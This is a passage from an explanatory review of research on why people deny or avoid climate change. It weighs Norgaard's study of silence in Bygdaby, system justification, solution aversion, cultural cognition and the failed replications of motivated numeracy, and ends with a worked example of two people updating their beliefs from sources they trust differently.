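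These answers seem to favour low salience over social pressure as an explanation. However, if Norgaard is right, people would say "it didn't come up" even under social pressure, because they do not notice the norms they follow. This makes her theory hard to refute with a questionnaire. Her fieldwork is more useful, because people in Bygdaby said little beyond small talk even when the warm winter made the climate highly salient. Similarly, the weather was the most common topic among the Americans who did talk about climate change, and only one participant mentioned contacting elected officials.

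Free riding is another possible explanation. Everyone benefits when emissions fall, whether or not they helped, so a person can care about the climate and still leave the effort to others. Events in Bygdaby partly fit this explanation. The resort owner spent 17 million kroner (about $1.8 million) on snow-making equipment, so people there were willing to pay to solve a local problem when they would benefit themselves. The sociologist James Jasper, in his endorsement of Norgaard's *Living in Denial*, calls free riding "hardly a sufficient answer" to why people don't mobilise. Hulme quotes the book on how much political work residents did for the wider world, which supports Jasper's view because campaigners for distant causes are also tempted to leave the work to others. Free riding could easily explain why residents kept driving, but it doesn't explain their silence very well, since talking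 takes almost no effort.

People who accept climate science may also keep quiet because they wrongly think they are in a minority, and their silence can then mislead others. Psychologists call this error pluralistic ignorance. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, tested the idea on 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated the share of their compatriots who thought humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. The average underestimate ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

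Geiger and colleagues then told a random half of the participants the true figure. Among those who accepted human-caused climate change, this increased willingness to voice an opinion to strangers by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the plausible range included zero. It did not change their willingness to alter their own lives or their support for government action. In a small follow-up in Brazil, people who saw the correction gave estimates 10.8 points higher than those who did not, which suggests that they had taken it in. So the mistake is real, but it probably accounts for little of the silence. This explanation fits Bygdaby especially badly, where one environmentally active man said "But they know" of people who did not want to hear about environmental problems.

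### What one town can establish

Norgaard's fieldwork is good evidence against the idea that people fail to act only because they lack information. One well-documented town of informed, worried and inactive people is enough to show that knowledge and concern do not always lead to action, but it cannot show how common such towns are. She chose interviewees partly because they knew about local affairs and could express their views, so they may have been better informed than their neighbours.

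It is harder still to establish why people avoided the subject. Norgaard had no comparison town and did not observe the same town in an ordinary winter. She acknowledges that nobody can prove that denial caused the inaction, since people are rarely aware of when they stop thinking about something. Even the extent of the silence is uncertain. In her 2006 article, she writes that the local newspaper did not discuss global warming, but Hulme, describing her book, says that both local and national papers linked the warm winter to global warming. In *Implicatory denial*, Norgaard (2017) presents denial as only one element in the inaction of wealthy countries.

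The theory also covers only part of what people mean by climate denial. Almost everyone in Bygdaby accepted that the climate was changing, so their denial was implicatory, not literal. Harding (2015), in a review of *Living in Denial*, points out that the residents had many reasons to deceive themselves but no interest in deceiving others, unlike right-wing politicians who dispute the science. Some Norwegians also reject the science. Lundheim and Löfström (2025), writing about wind power, describe Norway as a country with many climate sceptics.

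Norms like those in Bygdaby might still contribute to disbelief elsewhere. Among people who regard climate change as a hoax, admitting to worry about it could be as awkward as spoiling a pleasant evening in Bygdaby, and could have worse consequences. But this explanation is a version of the identity account, and Norgaard met too few sceptics to test it.

### Later studies

Norgaard and her colleague Barbara Sutton extended the idea beyond the climate in 2013, in an article on how people in Argentina and the United States avoid knowledge of human rights violations by the state. Other researchers have found similar norms among people who know a great deal about climate change. *No one talks about it*, a study of silence in universities, describes interviews in which Australian climate scientists said they played down their emotions to appear rational, to avoid attacks from climate deniers,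 and to protect themselves and their families in everyday life. The study also cites evidence that the norm that scientists should be dispassionate leads them to tone down statements that might sound alarmist. These scientists work on the evidence every day, so ignorance is even less likely to explain their reticence than that of people in Bygdaby.

Larger surveys support the distinction between rejecting the science and resisting its implications. In *Shades of Swedish climate scepticism*, Lindvall and Mendy (2026) surveyed 5,280 people in Sweden and found that relatively few doubted the scientific evidence, while more doubted that cutting emissions was necessary or would work. These doubts differ somewhat from what Norgaard described, because people who tell an interviewer that climate policy is pointless are stating an opinion, whereas most residents of Bygdaby thought the problem was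 serious but avoided it.

The stories people tell to justify inaction are easier to measure than silence. Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, wrote 48 survey questions about 12 arguments that accept climate change but excuse doing little about it, and surveyed a representative sample of 1,580 Americans. In DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), they name shifting responsibility to others as a familiar tactic, and "Norway is a little land" is an example of it. They also report that presenting climate policy mainly as a threat to social justice significantly reduced support for government action. But this was a single survey, so the opposition to climate policy may have come first.

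## Defending the economic order and rejecting the remedy

Norgaard argued that the silence in Bygdaby helped to legitimise Norway's oil industry, but she could not show that residents kept quiet to protect it. System justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 1994, proposes that people do have a motive to defend the existing order. Since 2010, Jost and his colleagues have used the theory to explain climate denial.

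### Why people would defend the system

Jost traces the motive to the needs for certainty about how the world works, for security, and for belonging among like-minded people. Someone who believes that hard work brings success knows what to expect from life, has less reason to fear ruin, and probably agrees with her neighbours. According to the theory, these needs can outweigh self-interest, so poor people may defend an economy that keeps them poor.

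Psychologists measure system justification by asking people how far they agree with statements about their society. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic*, Erin Hennes, Irina Feygina and Jost give examples from two questionnaires. One is about society in general, with items such as "Most policies serve the greater good." The other is about the economy, and people score high on it if they agree that "If people work hard, they almost always get what they want" and see nothing unfair in an economy that produces both extreme wealth and extreme poverty.

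Climate science is awkward for high scorers because it implies that an economy they admire is at fault and must change. People who mind the blame would probably resist the science whatever the remedy, but those who mind only the change might accept the science if they liked the remedy better.

In *The ideological divide and climate change opinion*, Jacquet, Dietrich and Jost (2014) distinguish system justification from two other motives for distorting evidence, protecting one's self-esteem and protecting one's group. They admit that these two are often hard to separate, because many cherished beliefs come with membership of a party or culture. System justification is hard to separate from party loyalty for the same reason.

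### Do people who defend the system deny climate change?

Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith published three studies in 2010. In the first two, people who scored higher on system justification, the tendency to see American society as fair, were more likely to deny environmental problems. In the second, they also did less for the environment. Conservatives and men scored higher than liberals and women, which partly explained why they were more sceptical about environmental problems.

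The explanation of the political gap is partly circular. Believing that the economy rewards hard work is close to what Americans mean by economic conservatism, so the finding nearly amounts to the claim that conservatives doubt climate change because they are conservative. The result for gender does not have this problem, because trusting the economy is not part of what it means to be a man. Both results are correlational, however, and some people may have become critical of the economy only after they accepted that it was warming the planet.

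Hennes and her colleagues looked for a process that could connect the two beliefs, and published their main results in 2016 as *Motivated Recall in the Service of the Economic System*. They proposed that people who want to think well of the economy misremember evidence against it. *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic* describes a study in which people watched clips from a television newscast and later tried to recall the details. High scorers on system justification remembered smaller temperature increases, lower sea levels and less reliable historical data than low scorers did.

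A simpler explanation for that result is that people who already doubt climate change may forget figures that don't fit their beliefs, whatever they think of the economy. To rule this out, the researchers tried to vary how motivated participants were to defend the system. They led some to believe that the political system strongly affected their lives and others that it had little effect, on the theory that people are keener to defend a system they depend on.

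Participants who felt more dependent made more mistakes about a newspaper article they had read, and all the mistakes favoured the system. For example, they remembered a smaller human share of carbon emissions than the article had reported. The article also mentioned scientists who had found errors in a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. These scientists accepted human-caused warming, but participants remembered them as sceptics.

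The team's research assistants also stopped pedestrians in a New York park in summer and asked them to estimate the temperature. Those who scored high on system justification gave lower estimates, as did those whom the assistants had reminded of their dependence on the system.

Another of the experiments published in 2016 varied how secure the economy seemed. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, one group heard a podcast saying that the US economy had recovered from the recession, another heard that the recession was continuing, and a control group heard no podcast. All three groups then watched a NASA documentary about the evidence for climate change. Pacific Standard's *How to Counteract Climate Change Inaction and Denial* (2016) reports that high and low system justifiers no longer differed in what they recalled if they had heard that the economy was strong. According to the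 theory, people who feel sure of the economy have less need to protect it from bad news.

Hennes herself called for more research because the samples were relatively small. In the podcast experiment, participants also answered the questions about their support for the economic system only after hearing the podcast and watching the documentary. Either could have changed their answers and therefore who counted as a high system justifier.

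### A patriotic case for the environment

If people reject environmentalism because it seems to attack their society, they might accept it as a way of protecting that society. Feygina and colleagues tested this in their third study, with 41 students at New York University. All the students read a paragraph about how much a person's job, health care and marriage depend on the country they live in. One group also read that "Being pro-environmental allows us to protect and preserve the American way of life" and that conserving natural resources is patriotic. The students then rated how likely they were to act in environmentally friendly ways. Once they thought the study was over, they could sign seven petitions.

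Students who scored higher on system justification tended to have weaker intentions to help the environment, but this tendency disappeared among those given the patriotic message. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but each group had only about 20 students, and the evidence for more specific effects was weaker. For example, the increase in intentions among strong system justifiers who got the message had a p-value of 0.09.

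Inkuk Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 567 American adults in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*. The message did not significantly change the relation between system justification and intentions (p = 0.67), but it did change the relation with petition signing (p = 0.004). Among people well above average in system justification, about 49% signed most of the petitions after reading the message, compared with 34% without it. Among people well below average, the message seemed to backfire, with 47% signing most of them instead of 61%. Further checks confirmed neither difference and found a reliable benefit only among people with extremely high system justification scores.

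Kim and colleagues also added a group who read nothing. In this group, unlike the other two, stronger system justifiers had weaker intentions to help the environment. So the paragraph about dependence on one's country, which both original groups had read, may have weakened this relation. They suggest the paragraph could discourage critics of the status quo, who would otherwise be keen to act. That would fit the theory if feeling dependent on a system makes even its critics more protective of it. But the result also means the original control group was not a neutral comparison.

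Unlike those two experiments, the 63-country study by Vlasceanu and colleagues measured belief in climate change. One of its 11 interventions was a longer version of the patriotic message. In the American version, participants read that floods and wildfires were threatening the homes and lives of millions of Americans, and that protecting the environment would ensure that "the United States remains the United States." The message raised average belief by 0.85%, support for climate policies by 0.74% and willingness to share climate information by 5.81%. It did not affect tree planting, although an exploratory analysis that accounted for how long each intervention took showed an increase.

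These gains are small, but they count against the theory that any threat to the national way of life makes people defensive. Defenders of the theory could reply that the message described floods and fires, not capitalism, as the threat, and gave people a patriotic way to respond.

Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, reanalysed data from 60 of the countries to compare how liberals and conservatives responded. The patriotic message increased belief among both groups, but it increased policy support only among liberals and reduced tree planting among conservatives. But in a large, nationally representative American sample, a patriotic message increased both belief and policy support among both groups.

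A similar approach appeals to moral values that conservatives tend to hold, such as loyalty and respect for authority. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* records that a preregistered replication (one with a plan published in advance) by Voit and colleagues failed in 2026. Across two studies, such appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Framing climate action as a defence of the nation can shift belief slightly, but nobody has shown that it removes the reason conservatives doubt the science.

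### Is there anxiety behind the ideology?

System justification belongs with the ideology account, but in theory it also relieves anxiety. According to Jost and Hunyady, whom Kim and colleagues cite, believing that society is stable and just prevents stress, gives people hope and a sense of control, and provides something to fall back on when they are threatened.

On this view, fear and ideology are two stages of one process. A man reads that warming will bring famine and becomes uneasy. He reassures himself that the economic system basically works, and to keep believing that, he concludes that the scientists are exaggerating. In a survey, his economic beliefs would predict his denial, but fear would have started the process.

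Jacquet and colleagues cite two studies that could fit this explanation. In one, Finnish students who saw climate change as a threat to their country's system were more inclined to defend the system, and students who defended it were more likely to deny human-caused climate change. In the other, which used nationally representative Australian surveys, people who strongly defended the economic system had fewer negative feelings about climate change.

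Like the calm sceptics Haltinner and colleagues surveyed, the Australians may never have been afraid. The Finnish study did not randomly assign students to feel threatened. In the French experiments, attempts to create a threat did not raise denial. The two-stage account requires that fear strengthen people's faith in the system and that this faith then reduce their fear. Evidence that calm people defend the system does not establish either step.

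Jost has argued more broadly that conservatism itself serves a need to manage uncertainty and threat. Jacquet and colleagues apply this to climate change. They argue that conservatives tend to be more sensitive to threatening messages, so even a little fear may make them defensive. This could explain why frightening climate news would lead to denial more often on the right than on the left. Without a defensive reaction of this kind, greater sensitivity to threat should make conservatives worry more about climate change than liberals do, but they worry less.

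For a time, physiological research seemed to support the idea that conservatives are more sensitive to threat. Oxley and colleagues (2008), in *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits*, tested 46 American adults with strong political beliefs. They measured how much participants sweated when they saw threatening pictures, such as a large spider on a frightened person's face, and how hard they blinked at a sudden loud noise. People with stronger reactions were more likely to support defence spending, capital punishment and other policies that the researchers saw as protecting society from threats.

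In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* (2020), Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues repeated the study with 202 people and did not find the original pattern. Their looser versions of the experiment, with 352 people in the United States and 81 in the Netherlands, did not support it either. The original sample was so small that chance could easily have produced its result.

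The failed replications do not refute everything Jost says about threat. Some conservatives may think the world is more dangerous than liberals do without sweating more at a picture of a spider, since questionnaires about danger don't measure bodily reflexes. But the bodily evidence was supposed to show that conservatives react more strongly to threat in general, before politics gives them specific things to fear. Without that evidence, it is more plausible that conservatives and liberals are about equally sensitive to threat but see different things as threatening.

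### Same problem, different remedy

Campbell and Kay argued in *Solution Aversion* (2014) that many conservatives may find the remedy for climate change more threatening than the problem. HuffPost Canada (2014) reported that they thought denial came from fear of the solutions and not of the problem itself. Doubting a problem for this reason is a logical mistake, because the merits of a carbon tax have no bearing on how much the planet will warm.

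In their main climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then considered a proposed policy. For some participants the policy emphasised government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and for others the free market, such as innovation in green technology. *Denying problems when we don't like the political solutions* (2014), a press release from Duke University, where both researchers worked, gives the share who then believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees.

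| Proposed remedy | Republicans who accepted the forecast | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | 22% | No difference between the two remedies |
| Free market | 55% | No difference between the two remedies |

The difference among Republicans is much larger than the effects of most climate messages. Fear of the climate does not easily explain it, since everyone read the same forecast. According to the release, Campbell and Kay found that Republicans' opposition to regulation may explain their doubts better than any difference in how much the two parties fear climate change. Campbell said that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

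The size of the effect is uncertain. The three experiments in the release each had between 120 and 188 participants, including members of both parties. If the climate experiment had 188, divided equally between the parties and the two policies, only 47 Republicans would have read each policy. With groups of that size, a 33-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 52 points.

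The question was also narrower than whether climate change is real. A Republican who expected two degrees of man-made warming would have counted as rejecting the forecast. So the experiment is better evidence about doubt over how serious climate change will be than about whether a disliked remedy makes people deny that the planet is warming or that humans are responsible.

Liberals showed a similar bias when the topic was crime. Campbell and Kay asked people about violent break-ins and paired the problem with a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposal was for looser laws. This counts against the idea that denial comes from an especially anxious conservative mind, since liberals also doubted a frightening problem when they disliked the remedy.

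### Economic belief or party loyalty?

Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership." His experiment alone cannot show this, because in American politics a carbon tax is both a form of regulation and a Democratic policy.

In one experiment that Jacquet and colleagues describe, 337 Americans chose between a regular airline ticket and a more expensive one that included a charge for carbon dioxide emissions. Among Republicans, 56% chose the more expensive ticket when researchers called the charge an "offset," but only 23% did when researchers called it a "tax." The charge was the same, so the word alone put many Republicans off. Ideology could explain this, because opposition to government intervention is a reason to dislike taxes but not voluntary payments.

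In the other experiment, participants received $2 and had to buy either an ordinary light bulb or an energy-saving one. All of them knew that the energy-saving bulb would last longer and cut their bills. When it cost three times as much as the ordinary bulb, conservatives and moderates were less likely to buy it if it had a label saying it was good for the environment. The label doesn't regulate anyone, so economic beliefs are a poor explanation. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that conservatives may have wanted to avoid looking like environmentalists, which is an identity motive. When the two bulbs cost the same, nearly everyone bought the energy-saving one, regardless of their politics or the label.

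Both of these experiments measured what people would buy, not what they believed. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) returned to how people judge problems. In four experiments, the researchers took issues that did not divide liberals and conservatives and paired them with a solution that suited one side. The issues quickly became divisive. People whose politics clashed with the solution treated the problem as less serious. People who liked the solution treated the problem as more serious, a reaction the researchers call solution attraction.

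Using fresh issues made sense because decades of party conflict have already shaped attitudes to climate change. The results suggest that a political remedy can create a division where there was none before. But Campbell and Kay also ran the original experiments, so this is not an independent replication. Kafka and colleagues also measured how important people thought an issue was, not whether they thought it existed.

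They also found that the zero-sum belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense played a part. This makes solution aversion look less purely ideological than Campbell suggested in 2014. Someone who plays down a problem because solving it would help the other party is acting partly out of loyalty to their own.

Solution aversion may also involve less bias than it seems. Suppose a politician who has always wanted higher taxes announces an emergency that only higher taxes can solve. A listener might reasonably suspect exaggeration, even if she has no wish to disbelieve. This is Druckman and McGrath's point about trust in sources. In the climate experiment, the forecast was the same in both versions, but Republicans may have trusted it less when it came with a remedy they associated with their opponents. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the forecasters had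 no part in choosing the remedy.

Conservatives seem willing to help the climate when the remedy involves no political demands. In the control group of the international study, Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that people on the right believed in climate change less than people on the left and supported climate policies less. But in the tree-planting task, the two groups planted almost exactly the same number of trees, about five out of a possible eight. The task involved checking numbers on a screen and required no tax or regulation, so solution aversion gives conservatives no reason to refuse. Still, planting trees is popular for reasons unrelated to warming, and willingness to do such a small task may be weak evidence of how people respond to larger demands.

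### Feeling threatened by climate policy

Kim and colleagues cite two studies consistent with the idea that people doubt climate change because they dislike the remedies. Campbell and Kay found that Republicans' denial could be partly explained by a belief that climate solutions would harm the American economy. Clarke and colleagues studied "mitigation threat," the perception that climate policy endangers the social and economic status quo. This perception statistically accounted for the link between denial and two right-wing outlooks, one favouring obedience to authority and the other favouring hierarchy between social groups.

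Stanley, Leviston and colleagues (2025) tested the integrated threat model in *Conservative opposition to climate policy may be partially threat-based*. According to this model, conservatives see less threat in climate change and more threat in climate policy than liberals do. The policy may seem to endanger their livelihood or the country's economy, or to threaten a way of life, for example if it means eating less meat or giving up petrol cars. The model predicts that this difference in perceived threat explains why conservatives support climate policy less than liberals do.

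Stanley and colleagues ran three studies, with 5,110, 299 and 552 participants. People with more conservative views saw climate change as less of a threat and climate policy as more of one. These perceptions accounted for part of the relation between ideology and policy support. The model predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from surveys taken at one point in time. People who already oppose a policy on principle, or because their party does, are likely to call it threatening when asked.

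To see whether perceived threat is a cause, Stanley and colleagues tried to increase it by prompting people to think about the economic or cultural consequences of climate policy. Conservatives did not feel more threatened by the policy afterwards or become more concerned about it. Because the prompts did not increase perceived threat, the experiment provides little evidence about what would have happened if they had.

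The reminder may have failed because conservatives already had the costs of climate policy in mind. Or their answers about threat may express a settled opposition to climate policy, in which case the sense of threat would result from that opposition and could not explain it. Stanley and colleagues conclude that these concerns are hard to shift experimentally and only partly explain why conservatives support climate policy less. Their study was also about support for policy, and a person can oppose a carbon tax while accepting the findings of climate science.

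There is little sign that fear of a warming planet makes conservatives deny it, since they report feeling less threatened by climate change than liberals do. They report feeling more threatened by what governments might do about it, and experiments on solution aversion suggest that changing the remedy can change how serious the problem seems. But people who report feeling threatened are not necessarily afraid. An economist who calmly expects a carbon tax to slow growth may give the same answer on a questionnaire as a coal miner who lies awake worrying about his job, although only the miner has a fear that disbelief could relieve.

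## Cultural cognition and reasoning that protects group identity

A coal miner worried about his job may also doubt climate science because his friends do. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has studied this kind of pressure with a group of psychologists and lawyers. Their theory, cultural cognition, holds that people's values about how to organise society shape which risks they believe in. They attribute this to identity-protective reasoning, in which people avoid conclusions that could cut them off from a group they depend on.

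### Two scales of values

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) measured the values of 1,540 US adults on two scales. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale is about whether authority should depend on social rank, including rank based on gender, race and class. People who agree that society must drastically reduce inequality between such groups score towards the egalitarian end. The individualism–communitarianism scale is about whether people should look after themselves without help or interference. People who want the government to limit individual choices for the good of society score towards the communitarian end.

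The theory predicts that people at opposite corners of these scales will clash over environmental risks. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, and they sense that acknowledging such risks would justify restricting both. Egalitarian communitarians blame commerce and industry for inequality, so they find it easy to believe that industry is also dangerous. In principle, egalitarian communitarians could therefore exaggerate a risk as readily as hierarchical individualists dismiss one.

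This is close to solution aversion, and asking whether government should limit people's choices is close to asking about economic ideology. So even a strong correlation between these scales and climate denial would not help us choose between the identity and ideology accounts. Kahan's theory belongs with the identity account because it explains the correlation by what people stand to lose if they disagree with their friends.

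### Why a mistaken belief can pay

Kahan and colleagues give the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City. His vote and his shopping are too insignificant to affect the climate, whatever he believes about it. But if he tells his co-workers that he is anxious about climate change, they may shun him. An English professor in Boston would run a similar risk if she told her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax.

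Suppose, for illustration, that unchecked warming would cost the refinery worker $100,000 over his lifetime, and that there is a one-in-ten-million chance his own actions will decide whether the world prevents it. Being right about the climate is then worth one cent to him on average, which is less than almost any friendship is worth. On this argument, it is rational for him to believe what his friends believe, and any fear he has is of their contempt rather than of warming. But if everyone reasons this way, the result is disastrous, because society fails to agree on facts it needs.

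Strictly, the argument shows only that people benefit from saying what their group accepts. The refinery worker could accept the science privately and keep quiet about it, as the people of Bygdaby did. Kahan and colleagues reply that people unconsciously look for and believe information that supports their group's attitudes, partly to avoid the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. That seems plausible, since pretending for years is hard work. But they offered this interpretation as provisional and called for experiments to test it, and their survey did not measure how much anyone suffers for dissenting.

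### Better reasoners, wider gap

The survey tested cultural cognition against a more familiar explanation, that people worry too little about climate change because they know little science and rely on quick intuitions. If that were true, concern should rise with scientific knowledge and reasoning ability.

Kahan and colleagues tested science literacy with National Science Foundation questions on basic physics and biology, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms and whether antibiotics kill viruses. They tested numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with 14 word problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the two would cost $1.20 together. The right answer is 5 cents. Problems like this test whether people check their intuitions as well as whether they can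 do arithmetic. Participants also rated the risk of climate change from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk).

Across the whole sample, concern fell very slightly as science literacy (*r* = −0.05) and numeracy (*r* = −0.09) rose. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variance in concern. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of “science aptitude” see more risk*, Kahan expressed the same result as test scores. The less concerned participants answered an average of 12.6 out of 22 questions correctly, and the more concerned answered 12.3.

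Values made a much bigger difference. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4. The average member of each group was an independent who leaned towards a party, yet their ratings were further apart than party and ideology would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

The near-zero overall result combined opposite trends in the two groups. Among egalitarian communitarians, concern rose with the combined score for science literacy and numeracy (*r* = 0.08), while among hierarchical individualists it fell (*r* = −0.12). The groups were therefore furthest apart among people with the highest scores. Kahan and colleagues found the same widening gap when they asked about nuclear power.

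The trends are slight. Among hierarchical individualists, the score accounts for about 1.4% of the variance in concern, so the survey does not show that learning science turns conservatives into deniers. But if ignorance were the main cause of the division, the gap should have narrowed as scores rose, and it did not. The survey is weaker evidence that able people use their skills to defend their group, because, like educated people, they may simply know better what their side thinks.

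### Knowing what scientists say

In a later paper, *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan argues that asking people whether they believe in climate change measures who they are rather than what they know. He begins with a true-or-false statement about evolution, that humans developed from earlier species of animals. A relatively non-religious American with an average score on a science test has about an 80% chance of answering "true," while a relatively religious American with the same score has about a 30% chance. When the statement began with the words "According to the theory of evolution," the difference disappeared. The religious participants knew what the theory says but would not profess belief in it.

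Answers about the climate followed a similar pattern in 2014. Among people with average science comprehension, a liberal Democrat had about an 80% chance of saying that humans are the main cause of warming, and a conservative Republican about a 20% chance. Among people one standard deviation above average, the figures were 90% and 15%. Kahan then wrote a separate test of climate knowledge, designed to avoid asking people to take sides. He concluded that Americans with different cultural values disagree very little about what climate science has established.

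Other evidence on this is mixed. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Pasek in which 72% of strong Republicans knew that scientists blame humans for climate change, but only 36% blamed humans themselves. So at least 36% of strong Republicans knew the scientists' view and did not share it. But when Stoetzer and Zimmermann paid people for accuracy, Republicans still gave higher estimates than Democrats of how many climate scientists have doubts. Kahan himself notes that about as many Americans reject the idea of a scientific consensus as reject human-caused warming.

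He can explain this if talk of a consensus has itself become partisan. He describes campaign videos in which a Democratic group mocked Republican politicians as "climate deniers" for disputing what 97% of scientists agree on. A viewer who identifies with those politicians may learn mainly that people who cite the 97% figure despise her. She would then be reluctant to acknowledge the consensus even if she knew about it, although paying for accurate answers should have reduced that reluctance.

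If many people know what scientists think and still disagree, ignorance cannot explain their denial. Loyalty to their group could explain it, but so could distrust of the scientists.

### A table about gun control

Testing whether people use reasoning skill selectively requires a problem with a correct answer. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave one to 1,111 US adults in 2013. Some participants saw the results of a fictional skin cream trial, while others saw those of a fictional study on whether banning concealed handguns in cities reduced crime.

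*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses these invented figures to illustrate the problem:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants in such experiments do not see the last column. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so the figures support gun control, but people who focus on the number 223 may conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that people who compared only the two figures in the top row, or only the two in the first column, would get the wrong answer. They also swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

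Kahan and colleagues predicted that people would check the data carefully only when they disliked what it first seemed to show. For example, a Democrat who is good with numbers would look again and find the mistake if her first glance suggested that the ban increased crime. She would stop there if it suggested that the ban worked, even if the data showed the opposite. Her numeracy should help her only when the correct answer is the one she wants. The researchers call this pattern motivated numeracy.

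Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Among those in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% got the skin-cream version right, but only 57% got the gun version right. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the cream. In the gun version, numeracy helped liberal Democrats considerably when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, but very little when the data showed that the ban increased it. Conservative Republicans showed the opposite pattern. As a result, political disagreement was greatest among the most numerate participants.

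The evidence for this last finding was weaker than its fame suggests. The top tenth of the sample was about 110 people, split across four versions of the problem and two political groups, or around 14 per combination. The test of whether the effect of numeracy depended on both politics and which result the gun data supported gave *z* = 2.17 (*p* ≈ 0.03).

### Repeating the experiment

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports the largest test of the result. Kahan and his colleague Ellen Peters had suggested that earlier replications might have failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a high-quality national panel, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. They registered their plan in advance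 and used the original numbers, but with five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped them by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them (p = 0.94 for the difference). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned the other way, with the less numerate half of participants doing 19 points better when the answer suited them and the more numerate half only 2 points better. This reversal was not statistically significant, and with around 470 people per topic, the result for guns alone is uncertain.

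Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier successful replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Some of these classifications are debatable. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) tested 746 Western Europeans with data on immigration, using both of Kahan's value scales. They reported reproducing the motivated numeracy effect but finding no extra polarization among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues count this as a failure, which is reasonable because the extra polarization is what made the original result surprising. Another listed failure comes from a study in which Ballarini and Sloman also tested a way to reduce bias. In 2017, a guest writer on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether that study was a convincing replication.

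*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) reports two British studies, with 556 and 1,198 participants, that adapted the task to climate policy. Each person judged two fictional sets of data, one showing that stricter regulations cut carbon dioxide emissions and one showing that they increased them. People tended to interpret the data in line with their existing views of such regulations. Numeracy did not strengthen or weaken this tendency, but more numerate participants were better at noticing that the two sets of data supported opposite conclusions.

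So people do interpret evidence in favour of their own side, but there is little sign that being good with numbers makes this bias worse. This removes the most striking explanation for the widening gap in the 2012 survey and weakens the case for treating such a gap as a sign of identity protection.

Even the original pattern would not prove that group loyalty was the motive. Most people check a result more carefully when it surprises them, even if they have no stake in it, so numerate people might have been relying on their earlier beliefs about guns rather than defending their party. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* reconstructs the mechanism proposed for the effect. When Stagnaro and colleagues took participants' earlier factual beliefs into account, the advantage for politically welcome answers fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so those beliefs do not seem to explain most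 of it.

### Honest people who trust different sources

A simple calculation shows how honest people who trust different sources could move apart, as Druckman and McGrath argue. The standard rule for updating a belief is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose Anna and Ben both start with even odds (a 50% chance) that warming is dangerous. Then a group of climate scientists publishes a report saying that it is.

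Anna trusts the scientists. She thinks there is a 90% chance they would publish such a report if warming were dangerous and a 10% chance if it were not, so her likelihood ratio is 90/10 = 9. Ben suspects that alarming results attract funding. He thinks the chances are 60% if warming is dangerous and 50% if it is not, so his ratio is 60/50 = 1.2. Anna's odds are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Ben's are 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. They started in agreement and read the same report, but they now differ by about 35 percentage points, even though neither wanted to reach a particular conclusion.

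A second report would still leave them far apart, with Anna at about 99% and Ben at 59%. Ben would reach 90% after about twelve reports in total, if he regarded each as independent. If he thinks climate scientists copy one another, extra reports will hardly change his view. If he also reads critics he trusts, he may become more doubtful the more he reads. That would produce the pattern in the 2012 survey, in which the best-informed people disagreed most, even if nobody were motivated to protect an identity.

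Kahan partly answers this by pointing out that Republicans and Democrats both respect scientists highly, and that Americans accept scientific evidence on most subjects without dividing into camps. Ben probably trusts scientists about antibiotics, so we can fairly ask why he trusts them less about the climate. He may distrust them because he dislikes what they say, but he could also have honest reasons. For example, he may think climate research is more political than medicine, or he may have heard this from people who have been right about other things.

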